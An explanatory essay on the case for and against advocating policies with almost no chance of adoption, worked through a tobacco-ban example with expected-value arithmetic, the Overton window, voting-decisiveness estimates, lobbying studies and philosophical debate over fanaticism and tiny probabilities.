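# Advocating policies that have almost no chance of being adopted

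## The choice an advocate faces

Advocates sometimes conclude that the best policy is one their government will almost certainly reject, such as a total ban on a product, the dismantling of every nuclear weapon, or the immediate end of an institution that most voters accept. They can argue openly for that policy, or for a smaller one that has a fair chance of passing. Campaigners against slavery quarrelled over this choice, and campaigners on climate, arms control and artificial intelligence (AI) quarrel over it now.

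Suppose the staff of a small tobacco-control charity think cigarette sales should be banned. The death toll makes that a reasonable view. In *The case for a smoker's licence*, the Australian public health researcher Simon Chapman (2012) estimated that tobacco kills about half of all prolonged users and wrote that no other commodity comes close. The staff expect a bill for a ban to fail this year and next. A friendly legislator has offered to sponsor a different bill, which would require every shop selling tobacco to have a licence. A shop would lose its licence for selling to children. The charity can afford only one campaign a year.

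The licensing bill would do some good, though perhaps not much. Chapman notes that experts rate retailer licensing poorly because authorities rarely prosecute or cancel a licence, since an inspector has to witness a sale to a minor. Stronger measures lie between the shop licence and the ban. Chapman proposed a licence for smokers, in the form of a smart card that they would renew every year for a fee and that would cap how many cigarettes they could buy. New applicants would have to take a test on the risks of smoking. Chapman admitted that this seemed "out there". The charity is therefore choosing from a range of measures, of which the stronger ones are mostly harder to pass.

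### Maximal, feasible, sincere, tactical

The ban is the charity's *maximal proposal*, meaning the policy an advocate thinks best and asks for in full, even though it goes far beyond what decision-makers will now accept. The shop licence is a *feasible measure*, meaning a smaller policy on the same problem that has a substantial chance of being adopted soon.

Calling a policy feasible is a forecast, and such forecasts can also be wrong. In 2024, AI safety advocates backed a California bill, SB 1047. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the bill as fairly light-touch because it covered only very large or costly AI models and mostly clarified an existing standard of care. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it.

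A proposal is *sincere* if its proposer wants it enacted. The charity's ban is sincere. Suppose instead that the staff privately thought a ban would only create a black market, and called for one to make licensing look mild. That would be a *tactical* demand, which its proposer inflates so that others can bargain it down. A minister hears the same words in both cases and can't easily tell which kind of demand it is, so ministers may doubt sincere advocates because others make tactical demands.

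### The Overton window

Discussions of this choice nearly always mention the *Overton window*, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without voters thinking them extreme. Joseph Overton, an executive at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s to answer prospective donors. According to the Mackinac Center, they were asking why they should fund an organisation that cannot pass laws when they could give to political campaigns. Overton replied that politicians can pass only what falls within a narrow range of ideas, and that a think tank can work to shift that range. He called it the "window of political possibilities". His colleagues renamed it the Overton window after he died in a plane crash in 2003.

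Russell (2006), in the centre's earliest article on the idea for general readers, describes a yardstick standing on end, with the most extreme policies on an issue at its two tips and every gradation in between. Only the policies along one stretch of the stick are politically possible at any time. Overton put the freer policies at the top, so unrestricted tobacco sales would sit near the upper tip and a total ban near the lower one. His usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s no politician there could seriously consider charter schools (publicly funded schools that run independently), but by the 2000s politicians could support them without losing elections. Russell credits growing public awareness of the options, but this is the think tank's account of its own cause, and it does not separate the effect of persuasion from everything else that changed in those years.

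According to Russell, Overton wanted the centre to educate lawmakers and the public instead of advocating policies directly, because only policies already inside the window will succeed, however vigorously a group campaigns. Brown, on Oxford University's practical ethics blog, also takes Overton to mean that there is little point in advocating what the public finds unacceptable, and that the effort should go into shifting the debate first. In popular use, the window has become a reason to do something different, which is to make extreme demands in order to stretch the range of acceptable policies towards them. Overton's colleagues did not expect much help from bold politicians either. Lehman (2009), then the centre's president, called it "a rare and special case" when a politician moves the window, since politicians mostly react to what society already accepts.

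On this advice, the tobacco charity would spend years changing what people think about selling cigarettes instead of drafting a ban. But it is hard to educate the public about the merits of a ban without advocating one, and Russell closes by quoting the economist Milton Friedman on keeping alternatives alive "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

The theory also has a practical weakness. Unless someone can say where the edge of the window lies before the vote, the claim that only policies inside the window pass is nearly true by definition.

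### No chance of what, and by when?

A *near-zero chance* here means a probability of adoption of about one per cent or less within a stated period. The period matters because a proposal with a constant one per cent chance of passing each year has about a ten per cent chance of passing within a decade and about a 26 per cent chance within thirty years. Real chances change sharply with elections and scandals, which is another reason to ask whether "it will never pass" refers to this session, this decade or all time.

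The answer also depends on who has to agree. Chapman's article mentions a milder proposal than the charity's ban, from a group in Singapore. From 2018, nobody born in 2000 or later would be able to buy tobacco at any age. Chapman thought that libertarian objections might make the plan "politically unacceptable". New Zealand's parliament passed a law of this type in December 2022, for people born from 2009 onwards, and a ban in the Maldives took effect in November 2025. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Bill received royal assent on 29 April 2026 (Partridge, 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*). From 1 January 2027, British shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*. Ireland's government was still only considering the idea in July 2026 (Burne, 2026, *Government 'considering' generational smoking ban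 in bid to outlaw cigarettes in future*).

Someone who said in 2012 that such a ban had no chance in the current session would have been right almost everywhere, but New Zealand passed one within about ten years, so it would have been wrong to say "never" there. A new coalition government then repealed the law before the sales ban had begun, which shows that an adopted policy may not last. Lehman makes the same point about Prohibition in the United States, which a social movement was strong enough to pass but not to keep in place.

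Some proposals can succeed only if many actors agree. Abolishing nuclear weapons, for example, requires the consent of all nine states that have them. If each state independently had an even chance of agreeing, the chance that all nine would agree would be one in 512. Each government's decision would depend partly on what the others did, so this figure is only illustrative, but it shows that a plan can be nearly hopeless even when each party might well agree to it.

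### Four acts of advocacy

"Advocating a ban" can mean at least four different things, and their downsides differ so much that it makes little sense to argue for or against them as a group.

- *Stating the view when asked.* A journalist or a minister asks the charity's director whether cigarettes should be legal, and the director says no. This takes a minute. The cost is whatever the listener thinks of the director afterwards, and a visibly evasive answer has a cost of that kind too.
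- *Publishing it.* The charity writes the case out in a report. That takes weeks, and opponents can quote the report for years. Chapman sketched the smoker's licence in 2005, set it out in full in 2012, and later counted 24,000 readers who had opened the article.
- *Campaigning for it.* Now the ban takes the year: the money, the volunteers, the meetings with legislators. The licensing bill loses the charity's help even if nobody at the charity has a bad word for it.
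- *Refusing anything less.* The charity tells its allies in the legislature to vote against licensing because licensing would legitimise the trade. If the vote is close, this can kill the bill.

An advocate can do some of these without the others. Chapman published a radical scheme, the smoker's licence, without rejecting other measures, and presented it as a complement to regulation of the industry. The charity could campaign for shop licences and still answer truthfully whenever someone asks about a ban.

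People often disagree about radical proposals because they have different acts in mind. In AI policy, MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urges people to say what they actually believe about the dangers "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.) The essay on SB 1047 reports a common view among AI safety people that pushing for a pause in AI development would alienate potential supporters, and that they should settle for nudges in the right direction. Both views could be correct, because the first is about stating and publishing beliefs, while the second is mainly about campaigning.

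### What the demand might gain

Defenders of maximal proposals justify them by benefits other than the small chance of outright adoption. The benefits they claim do not all come from the same act.

One is *anchoring*, the influence of a first number or demand on later judgments and counter-offers. If the charity opens by demanding a ban, a legislator who wants to meet it halfway may accept something stricter than shop licences. The charity benefits only if it is willing to settle for less than a ban. A bluff can anchor as well as an honest demand until someone calls it.

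A worked-out plan may go unused for a decade and then suit a government that needs one. Publishing the plan may be enough for this later uptake, and the charity could do that in a few weeks and spend the rest of the year on licensing.

Advocates may also be taken more seriously if they ask for a policy that matches the harm they describe. If an organisation says a product kills half its users but asks only that shops fill in a form, people may suspect that it doesn't quite believe its own figures. MIRI's essay makes a related claim about conversation, that people take a concern more seriously when the speaker treats it as sensible than when the speaker seems ashamed of it. This claim is based on experience, not an experiment. Unlike anchoring, this benefit depends on the advocate being sincere, or at least on listeners believing so.

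### What it might cost

The harms that critics name most often are lost credibility, *backlash* (opposition that the proposal creates or strengthens) and *displacement*, where one policy loses attention, votes or support because advocates pursue another on the same problem. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman surveyed two centuries of arguments against civil rights, wider voting and the welfare state, and found three recurring objections. They were aimed at the reforms themselves, but they also apply to demanding a reform, and they are a useful way to sort these harms.

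*Futility* is the objection that an attempt at change will leave everything important as it was. If the charity campaigns for a year and the legislature ignores it, the charity loses that year and whatever the licensing campaign would have achieved instead.

*Perversity* means that the attempt moves society in the opposite direction, as a backlash does. Shopkeepers and smokers who had never thought much about tobacco policy organise against the ban, stay organised, and defeat the next, more modest bill as well.

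*Jeopardy* means that the change, even if desirable in itself, endangers something people have already won. Lost credibility fits this well, because the charity has spent years becoming an organisation whose calls the minister returns, and the ban puts that at risk. Displacement fits more loosely, because the licensing bill is still only a prospect.

*tlevin's shortform* argues that AI policy advocates rely too heavily on the idea of the Overton window, and that radical proposals can make "you, your allies, and your ideas look unreasonable". This complaint falls under both perversity (damage to the ideas) and jeopardy (damage to the allies). tlevin prefers small wins that are hard to reverse and leave less to ask for, but admits to knowing of little systematic evidence on either side.

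Separating the possible drawbacks exposes some bad arguments. Hirschman observed that futility and perversity are hard to argue together, because a movement cannot both have no effect and have a strongly harmful one, so different critics tend to make the two arguments. A critic who says both that nobody will listen to the charity and that the charity will frighten the voters should explain which is more likely. The critic can consistently say that the campaign will probably do nothing and has a small chance of doing harm, but that is a weaker claim. Jeopardy is harder to dismiss. Hirschman noted that the general complaint that a reform costs too much requires a difficult comparison between unlike goods, whereas jeopardy sets one piece of progress against another, which makes the comparison easier and the argument more compelling. The comparison is easier still in the tobacco case, because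 both measures aim to prevent the same deaths.

An essay in The New York Review of Books sums up Hirschman's view of the objections he collected as "stupefying, mechanical, hyperbolic, and often wrong". *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) finds that the evidence sometimes supports them but that they are often speculation. Hirschman himself thought it remarkable that Edmund Burke had correctly predicted as early as 1790 that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy. Both sides need evidence, since "it will shift the window" is as easy to assert without it as "it will backfire".

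### Honesty and duty

Some reasons for speaking out also do not depend on results. In the 1919 lecture *Politics as Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber contrasted an ethic of conviction ("ethic of ultimate ends" in the English translation) with an ethic of responsibility. Followers of the first do what is right and leave the outcome to God, while followers of the second answer for the results they could foresee. Weber thought that a person with a true calling for politics needs both. Conviction may well be enough to decide whether the charity's director should tell a minister truthfully that they want a ban, but whether to spend the year campaigning for one depends mostly on the effects the campaign would have.

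## What the chance of adoption settles and what it does not

The tobacco charity believes that a ban on cigarette sales has almost no chance of being adopted this year. But the value of campaigning for the ban depends only on what the campaign would change. An advocate's *marginal effect* is how much the advocate's action changes the probability of an outcome. Campaigning for a bill that is unlikely to pass may have some marginal effect, while campaigning for one that is certain to pass anyway has none, however good the bill is.

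The usual way to compare actions with uncertain results is by *expected value*, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. For a campaign on behalf of a maximal proposal, the sum is:

> Net value = (change in the chance of the maximal proposal × its value) + (change in the chance of each smaller measure × its value) − (value of the best other use of the effort)

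The first product is the campaign's direct effect. The second covers all the campaign's effects on smaller measures on the same problem, so a useful anchor raises it and a backlash lowers it. The last term is there because the charity can afford only one campaign a year.

Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) complain in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* that philosophers of collective action have almost always weighed joining a cause against the joiner's own convenience. They think the choice between causes matters more, and that, other things equal, the reasons for joining a cause are proportional to the expected benefits of joining it.

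### The ban and the shop licence

As an invented example, suppose the ban would do 1,000 units of good by the charity's measure and the licensing bill would do 50. Suppose also that the ban has a 0.10 per cent chance of passing, and that a year's campaign would raise this to 0.15 per cent. The increase is 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005 as a probability, so the campaign's expected gain is 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5 units.

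The licensing bill has a 20 per cent chance of adoption. Each percentage point of that chance is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units, as much as the direct effect of the ban campaign. If the charity spent the year on licensing instead, it would add 3 points to the bill's chance, worth 1.5 units. The ban campaign is therefore the better choice only if it also raises the licensing bill's chance by more than 2 points.

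| Change the ban campaign makes to the bill's chance | Direct effect | Side effect | Best other use | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 0.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| −1 point | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| none | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| +2 points | 0.5 | +1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| +5 points | 0.5 | +2.5 | 1.5 | +1.5 |

The direct effect is the same in every row, so the side effect decides the sign. If the campaign cost the bill a single point, the charity would have done no more good than by taking the year off. (The sum slightly overcounts, since a shop licence is useless once selling cigarettes is illegal, but at these odds the error is less than a hundredth of a unit.)

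The ban's low chance of adoption limits the direct effect of campaigning for it, because a campaign can't add more to that chance than the total when the campaign ends. Here the total is 0.15 per cent, so even if the charity were responsible for all of it, the direct effect would be 1.5 units, the same as for licensing. If a proposal's chance is still one per cent or less after a campaign, the campaign's direct effect is at most a hundredth of the proposal's value.

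A small fraction of an enormous value may still be large. If the charity thought the ban was worth 10,000 units, the direct effect would be 5, and the campaign would beat licensing unless it reduced the bill's chance of passing by 7 percentage points or more. Much then depends on the valuation and on whether such small chances should count at all, which some philosophers would deny.

The charity should also use the same formula to value the alternative. A licensing campaign might make a ban less likely, for instance by persuading legislators that they had already dealt with tobacco. If it cut the ban's chance from 0.10 to 0.05 per cent, that would reduce the 1.5 units by 0.5, and the ban campaign would need to add only 1 point to the bill to match the licensing campaign.

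### Votes that decide elections

Statisticians and philosophers have studied small marginal effects most closely in voting. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2009), Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. They multiplied the probability that the voter's state would be necessary for victory by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The chance averaged 1 in 60 million and was about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most.

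Gelman (2016) made similar estimates for the next election without an incumbent. A vote in Nevada, Wisconsin or Pennsylvania had a 1 in 2 million chance of deciding the result and a vote in Maine 1 in 5 million, while voters in Oklahoma or Maryland had essentially no chance of making a difference in the electoral college. Each candidate's overall chance of winning was the same whichever state a voter lived in, so a voter who knew only that chance would have known very little about the effect of their own vote.

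*Voting as a rational choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) argues that even a one in 60 million chance of casting the decisive vote can justify voting, provided that the voter cares about other people, the stakes are high and the race is close. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett, 2020) sets out the algebra. If the better candidate's victory would benefit each of *N* citizens by an average of *b*, the total benefit is *b* × *N*. If the chance of casting the decisive vote is 1/*N*, the two *N*s cancel, and the expected benefit of one vote is half of *b*. It is half because a decisive vote only makes or breaks a tie, and Barnett assumes that each side has an even chance of winning a tie. The US government raises about $10,000 per citizen a year, so if one candidate would spend it 5 per cent more efficiently, *b* is $500. One vote is then worth an expected $250 to the public,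 which is more than voting costs most people.

Barnett assumes that both candidates have at least a 10 per cent chance, so the argument does not yet cover a near-hopeless cause. Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, derived a floor that does. Imagine a curve showing how probable each possible share of the vote is, and assume that it has a single peak. On at least one side of the halfway mark there is no peak, so the curve on that side never falls as it approaches the middle. That side holds at least as much probability as the underdog's chance of winning. The middle is lowest when this probability is spread evenly over the side's *n*/2 possible results, where *n* is the number of other voters. The chance of a decisive vote is therefore at least

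> 2 × (underdog's chance of winning) ÷ *n*

In an election with *n* voters and two evenly matched candidates, the chance that one vote decides the result is at least 1/*n*. If the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning, the minimum is 1/(5*n*), and with a 1 per cent chance it is 1/(50*n*). The minimum falls in proportion to the underdog's chance, so a vote for a cause with a 1 per cent chance can have as much expected value as a vote for one with an even chance if fifty times as much is at stake.

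Ord notes that the method also works for committees. If the ban had a 0.1 per cent chance of passing in a chamber with 100 other members, one extra supporter would have at least a 1 in 50,000 chance of deciding the outcome, worth 0.02 units on the charity's scale. But legislators often vote in party blocs, which can cluster the likely vote totals on either side of the halfway mark, with almost no chance of one in between. In that case the 1 in 50,000 minimum does not hold. The minimum also applies only once there is a vote.

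Some published estimates are far lower than any of these. The philosopher Jason Brennan put the chance of deciding an election the size of the 2004 US presidential election at about 1 in 10 to the power of 2,659. According to Ord, every voter in Brennan's model chooses at random with exactly the same probability of backing a given candidate, such as 50.5 per cent. With more than 120 million voters, random variation nearly cancels out, so the model makes a narrow but clear win almost certain and a tie almost impossible. If that probability could instead be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, the estimate would again be around 1/*n*. Ord points out that a single vote decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria in 1985, in an election with nearly 2.5 million voters.

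For advocates, most of a marginal effect comes from uncertainty about how much support a policy has. Someone who claims to know that 70 per cent of legislators oppose the ban and will keep opposing it has assumed that there is no marginal effect. But sometimes people do know roughly how much support there is. In the comments on *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, which discusses Ord's floor, Gelman (2024) adds that the chance of a presidential tie in California is "much much less" than 1 in 20 million. Gelman also rejects treating all tiny probabilities as zero, since one in a million and one in a billion can call for different decisions. The same applies to policies with a "near-zero" chance of adoption. If the charity's campaign raised the ban's chance by only a thousandth of what it hopes, the direct effect would be 0.0005 units, too small for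 anyone to bother with.

It is possible to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) uses a statistical forecasting model to estimate the chance that a single vote decides an election. But that model relied on election results, including close ones, and a country that has never come near to banning cigarettes has no such record.

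### How far lobbying moves a bill

Estimates of how campaigning affects legislation are rougher. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) studied 538 energy policies introduced in the US Congress in 2007 and 2008. Congress enacted 45 of them, and 387 never reached the floor of either chamber. Because the sample includes proposals that committees never seriously considered, it suits this question better than studies of famous votes.

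Industry lobbyists already act on the principle that a small change in a policy's chance of enactment can be worth paying for. Kang estimated that lobbying by all sides shifted the average policy's chance by only 0.05 percentage points. A lobbying group would have to spend at least $3 million to shift a policy's chance by 1.2 points, even if nobody else lobbied. Yet the average return on lobbying was 137 to 152 per cent, because the average policy was worth over $500 million to a group. For a policy worth $500 million, a 1.2-point shift is worth $6 million.

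These figures come from a model. Lobbyists disclosed their total spending but not how much went to each policy, so Kang inferred the split by assuming that groups spend until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) adds that the mere presence of these groups in Washington might keep some policies off the agenda. The estimates leave out this effect, which could matter a good deal for maximal proposals. If influence over tobacco policy cost anything like this much, the 3 points that the charity expects to add to the licensing bill's chances would look optimistic, although a modest bill should attract less well-funded opposition than federal energy law.

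Some bills move much further. Congress considered the Waxman–Markey climate bill in 2009 and 2010, and traders could bet on whether it would pass. Economists used the share prices of companies that lobbied on the bill to work out which ones expected to gain or lose, by checking whether each price rose or fell when the odds of passage improved. This method is described in *Political lobbying and climate policy* from emLab, an environmental economics group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The economists calculated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. The chance fell even though the expected winners spent more on lobbying than the expected losers.

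That is the combined effect of many companies, and no single charity could expect to match it, but it does show how much a feasible measure can lose. The licensing bill's chance of adoption could fall by up to 20 points, a loss of 10 units, while the ban's could fall by at most 0.10 points, a loss of 1. If a call for a ban brought the tobacco companies into a fight over licensing that they would otherwise have ignored, the bill's chance could plausibly fall by a few points. emLab also reports diminishing returns to lobbying on both sides, so the charity's year of work may achieve more where few others are working, which is sometimes an argument for the ban.

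### One contribution among many

Other groups would probably be campaigning for a ban too. If thirty already are, the charity has to ask what it would add by joining them.

Philosophers have argued over a similar problem about shopping. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) describes a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order. A customer who can't tell which purchase will do so has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and killed, which is an expected effect of one chicken. If the butcher ordered 144 at a time, the chance would be 1 in 144 and the expected effect would still be one. Similarly, if a minister gave way after every 10,000 letters, each letter would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a whole concession.

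Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that we often know more than this. In one example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, buying one shirt should cause Richard to print about one more, because it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing him to print 5,000 more. But it causes almost none, because this month's sales have virtually no chance of reaching exactly 18,001. Budolfson concludes that the chance of triggering an effect depends less on how many people are involved than on how far things are from the tipping point.

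A near-hopeless bill is usually more like Richard's T-shirts than Kagan's chickens. Suppose a ban needs 51 votes and has 8. Everyone in the legislature knows that persuading a ninth member will achieve far less this session than 1/51 of what the ban would achieve.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that spare stock and other buffers move the thresholds without removing them, and that we can know buffers exist without knowing where the thresholds are. Effects can also build up over time. Cattle ranchers may raise the same number of animals next year whatever one shopper does, but slightly lower profits could eventually lead one of them to switch to sheep. Hedden accepts that good evidence about the thresholds, and about what other people will do, usually lowers the expected effect of a single act. In a legislature the threshold is public and a whip can count votes,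 so Budolfson's objection is strong for any one session. Hedden's reply is stronger over a decade, in which the ninth supporter might recruit a tenth or end up chairing the health committee.

For some, it may not matter whether one contribution changes the result. The philosopher Julia Nefsky describes two responses to the problem that a single act seems to make no difference. One is to show that it might make a difference, and the other is to find a reason to act that does not depend on making one. A case of Nefsky's, retold by Nye and colleagues, shows that the second kind of reason has limits. Three people meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One has a $5 note, one has a $10 note and the third has a quarter. Together the notes buy three bars, and removing either would mean fewer. The quarter buys nothing, so its owner has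 little reason to put it in. A charity that adds its name to a long list of signatories may be in the same position, unless its name would bring in someone new.

The arguments about voting and chickens also use an easier test than the one the charity faces. They are meant to show that a small chance can outweigh an hour at the polls or the pleasure of a meal. Barnett admits in a footnote that, strictly speaking, a rational act has to beat every alternative, but then compares voting only with abstaining. The ban campaign has to beat the 1.5 units that the charity could get from licensing.

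### The length of the horizon

A policy with a small chance of passing each year has a much larger chance of passing over several decades. If the chance stays at 0.5 per cent a year and each year's result is independent of the others, the chance of failing 40 times in a row is 0.995 to the power of 40, or about 82 per cent. The policy therefore has about an 18 per cent chance of passing within 40 years.

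That 18 per cent is the policy's chance of adoption, but the campaign gets credit only for what it adds to that chance. The ban, for example, has a 0.10 per cent chance each year. If the campaign raises that to 0.15 per cent for one year, after which it drops back, the 40-year chance rises by about 0.05 points and the direct effect is still roughly 0.5 units. If the increase is permanent, the 40-year chance rises from 3.9 to 5.8 per cent. That is worth about 19 units, or somewhat less, since a ban in 2060 would come too late for many smokers. A permanent increase is a lot to expect from one year's work. If the increase halved every year, the direct effect would be about 1 unit, which is still less than that of licensing.

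A longer horizon also changes the case for licensing. If the bill had a 20 per cent chance every year, it would have an 89 per cent chance of passing within ten years without the charity's help. Adding 3 points to the first year's chance would add only 0.4 points to the ten-year chance, so the charity would mostly be helping the bill pass sooner. If the legislator's offer will not come again, the gain is still the full 3 points. Advocates who judge the ban over 40 years and the licence over one year are not comparing them on the same basis.

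The yearly chance is rarely constant or independent. Each year's vote involves many of the same legislators, voters and companies, so whatever blocked the ban last year will probably block it again. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a country would never accept the ban, and a 10 per cent chance that it is open to persuasion and has a 5 per cent chance of adopting the ban each year, the chance in the first year is 0.5 per cent, as before. But the 40-year chance is just under 9 per cent instead of 18. This kind of uncertainty about the country always lowers the cumulative chance, and every failure is some evidence that the country will never accept the ban.

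The annual chance of adoption can also rise over time. If it began at 0.5 per cent and rose by 0.05 percentage points each year, the chance of adoption within 40 years would be about 45 per cent. Perhaps more often, the annual chance stays close to zero for a long time, then jumps when a crisis or an election opens a policy window, a short period in which a previously blocked policy can pass. Forecasters may also have the starting figure wrong.

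A policy can have several chances of adoption even within one year. During the Congress that Kang studied, a bill to promote domestic energy production would have extended a tax credit for solar power. The bill failed, but legislators added the extension to the bill to rescue the financial industry, and that bill passed. The average policy in Kang's data appeared in three different bills, so expecting one bill to fail is not enough reason to expect the policy in it to fail.

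## Whether very small probabilities should count

If the tobacco charity values a ban at 10,000 units, a 1 in 2,000 chance of securing it is worth 5 units, which is enough to beat licensing. Many people distrust this kind of argument because it can justify almost any long shot if the claimed benefit is large enough.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the worry as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal says the larger promise is much less believable, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

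The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it, which gives Pascal an expected 100 happy days in exchange for one. Pascal values every extra happy day as much as the last, so he can't fault the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

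The mugger's argument also works without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny but realistic chances that everyday actions will affect it.

Philosophers call the underlying view *fanaticism*. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it roughly as follows:

> For any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* so large that a chance ε of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain.

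Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be must prefer a tiny probability ε of a large enough value *V* to a certain value *v*, because *V* only has to exceed *v* ÷ ε. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

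One way to stop tiny chances of enormous value from dominating a decision is to cap how much any outcome can count. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, a cap sometimes favours options that are better for nobody and worse for some people.

### Ignoring chances below a threshold

A simpler solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in response to the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every flip. The expected prize is infinite, but few people would pay much to play.

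Proposed thresholds differ enormously. In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Buffon reasoned that a healthy 56-year-old man ignores the risk of dying within the next day, which mortality tables put at about 1 in 10,190. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37. Bradley Monton, who defends the rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds.

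Buffon's argument assumes that people are right to ignore the risks they ignore. If the man ignored the same risk every day for ten years, he would have ignored about a 30 per cent chance of dying. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar point about seat belts. The risk from a single drive is tiny, but over a lifetime it adds up to about 1 in 100.

Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities either allows some choices that seem absurd or rules out some that seem reasonable. Under Monton's threshold, a chance of exactly 1 in 2 quadrillion still counts, so a large enough prize at those odds outweighs any certain good. Buffon's higher threshold avoids this, but it requires people to ignore many risks that engineers and doctors rightly take seriously.

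The rule's result also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, yet one of those orders is certain to occur. The ban's 0.15 per cent chance of passing is about 1 in 667, well above Buffon's threshold. If the charity listed twenty equally likely ways for it to pass, with different sponsors and vote totals, each would have a chance of about 1 in 13,000, which is below the threshold, and the charity would ignore them all.

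Kosonen considers grouping together equally good possibilities, which would treat the twenty routes to a ban as one again. But this can lead to choosing a plainly worse option. Suppose the threshold is just above 2 per cent, and two space programmes might extend humanity's future beyond the billion years it would otherwise have. Programme 1 offers a 3 per cent chance of two billion years and a 2 per cent chance of five billion. Programme 2 is identical except that one event with a 1 per cent chance leads to two billion years instead of five billion. Programme 1 is therefore never worse and sometimes better. But its chance of five billion years is below the threshold, so the rule counts only its 3 per cent chance of two billion. Programme 2 has a 4 per cent chance of two billion, so the rule ranks it higher. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for deciding which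 small chances to ignore will either produce fanatical verdicts of its own or lead to circular preferences.

People who follow the rule can also pay for things they could have had for nothing. Kosonen illustrates a closely related problem with lottery tickets. In a political version, there is a 1 in 200 chance of an election upset. After an upset, a campaign for the ban would have a 1 in 100 chance of success, and one for licensing would have a 1 in 10 chance. The ban is worth 1,000 units and licensing 50, so the charity would then choose the ban. Today, the chance of an upset followed by a ban is 1 in 20,000, which the charity ignores if it uses Buffon's threshold. The chance of an upset followed by licensing is 1 in 2,000, which is large enough to count. The charity would therefore pay a lawyer today to stop it from switching to the ban later, although it could stick to licensing for free.

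The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a more flexible rule, under which people may ignore chances below a threshold but don't have to, and the threshold varies from one decision to another. He argues that rationality can't demand infinite precision. This is reasonable, but it gives critics of long-shot advocacy little help, because an advocate who counts the small chance isn't being irrational either.

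### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is less strange than the alternatives, and that our intuitions about small chances are poor evidence against it. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In others, many people rated an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm as no worse than a safe one, and subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. These findings matter more for advocacy than Pascal's mugging does, because many political long shots have odds of about 1 per cent, and a feeling that such odds are "basically zero" should carry little weight.

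Another argument proceeds by small steps. Someone with a guaranteed benefit is offered a trade for one that is ten times as large but 1 per cent less likely. The trade seems worthwhile, and so does each further trade on the same terms. After 917 trades, the chance of getting anything is below 1 in 10,000. Anyone who prefers the original guarantee to this final gamble has to reject one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

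Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, be timid, or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A *reckless* theory favours giving up any certain good for a minute chance of something vast, while a *timid* one allows someone to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Francis, in *Summary*, a short account of their paper, gives everyday examples. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you have a lottery ticket.

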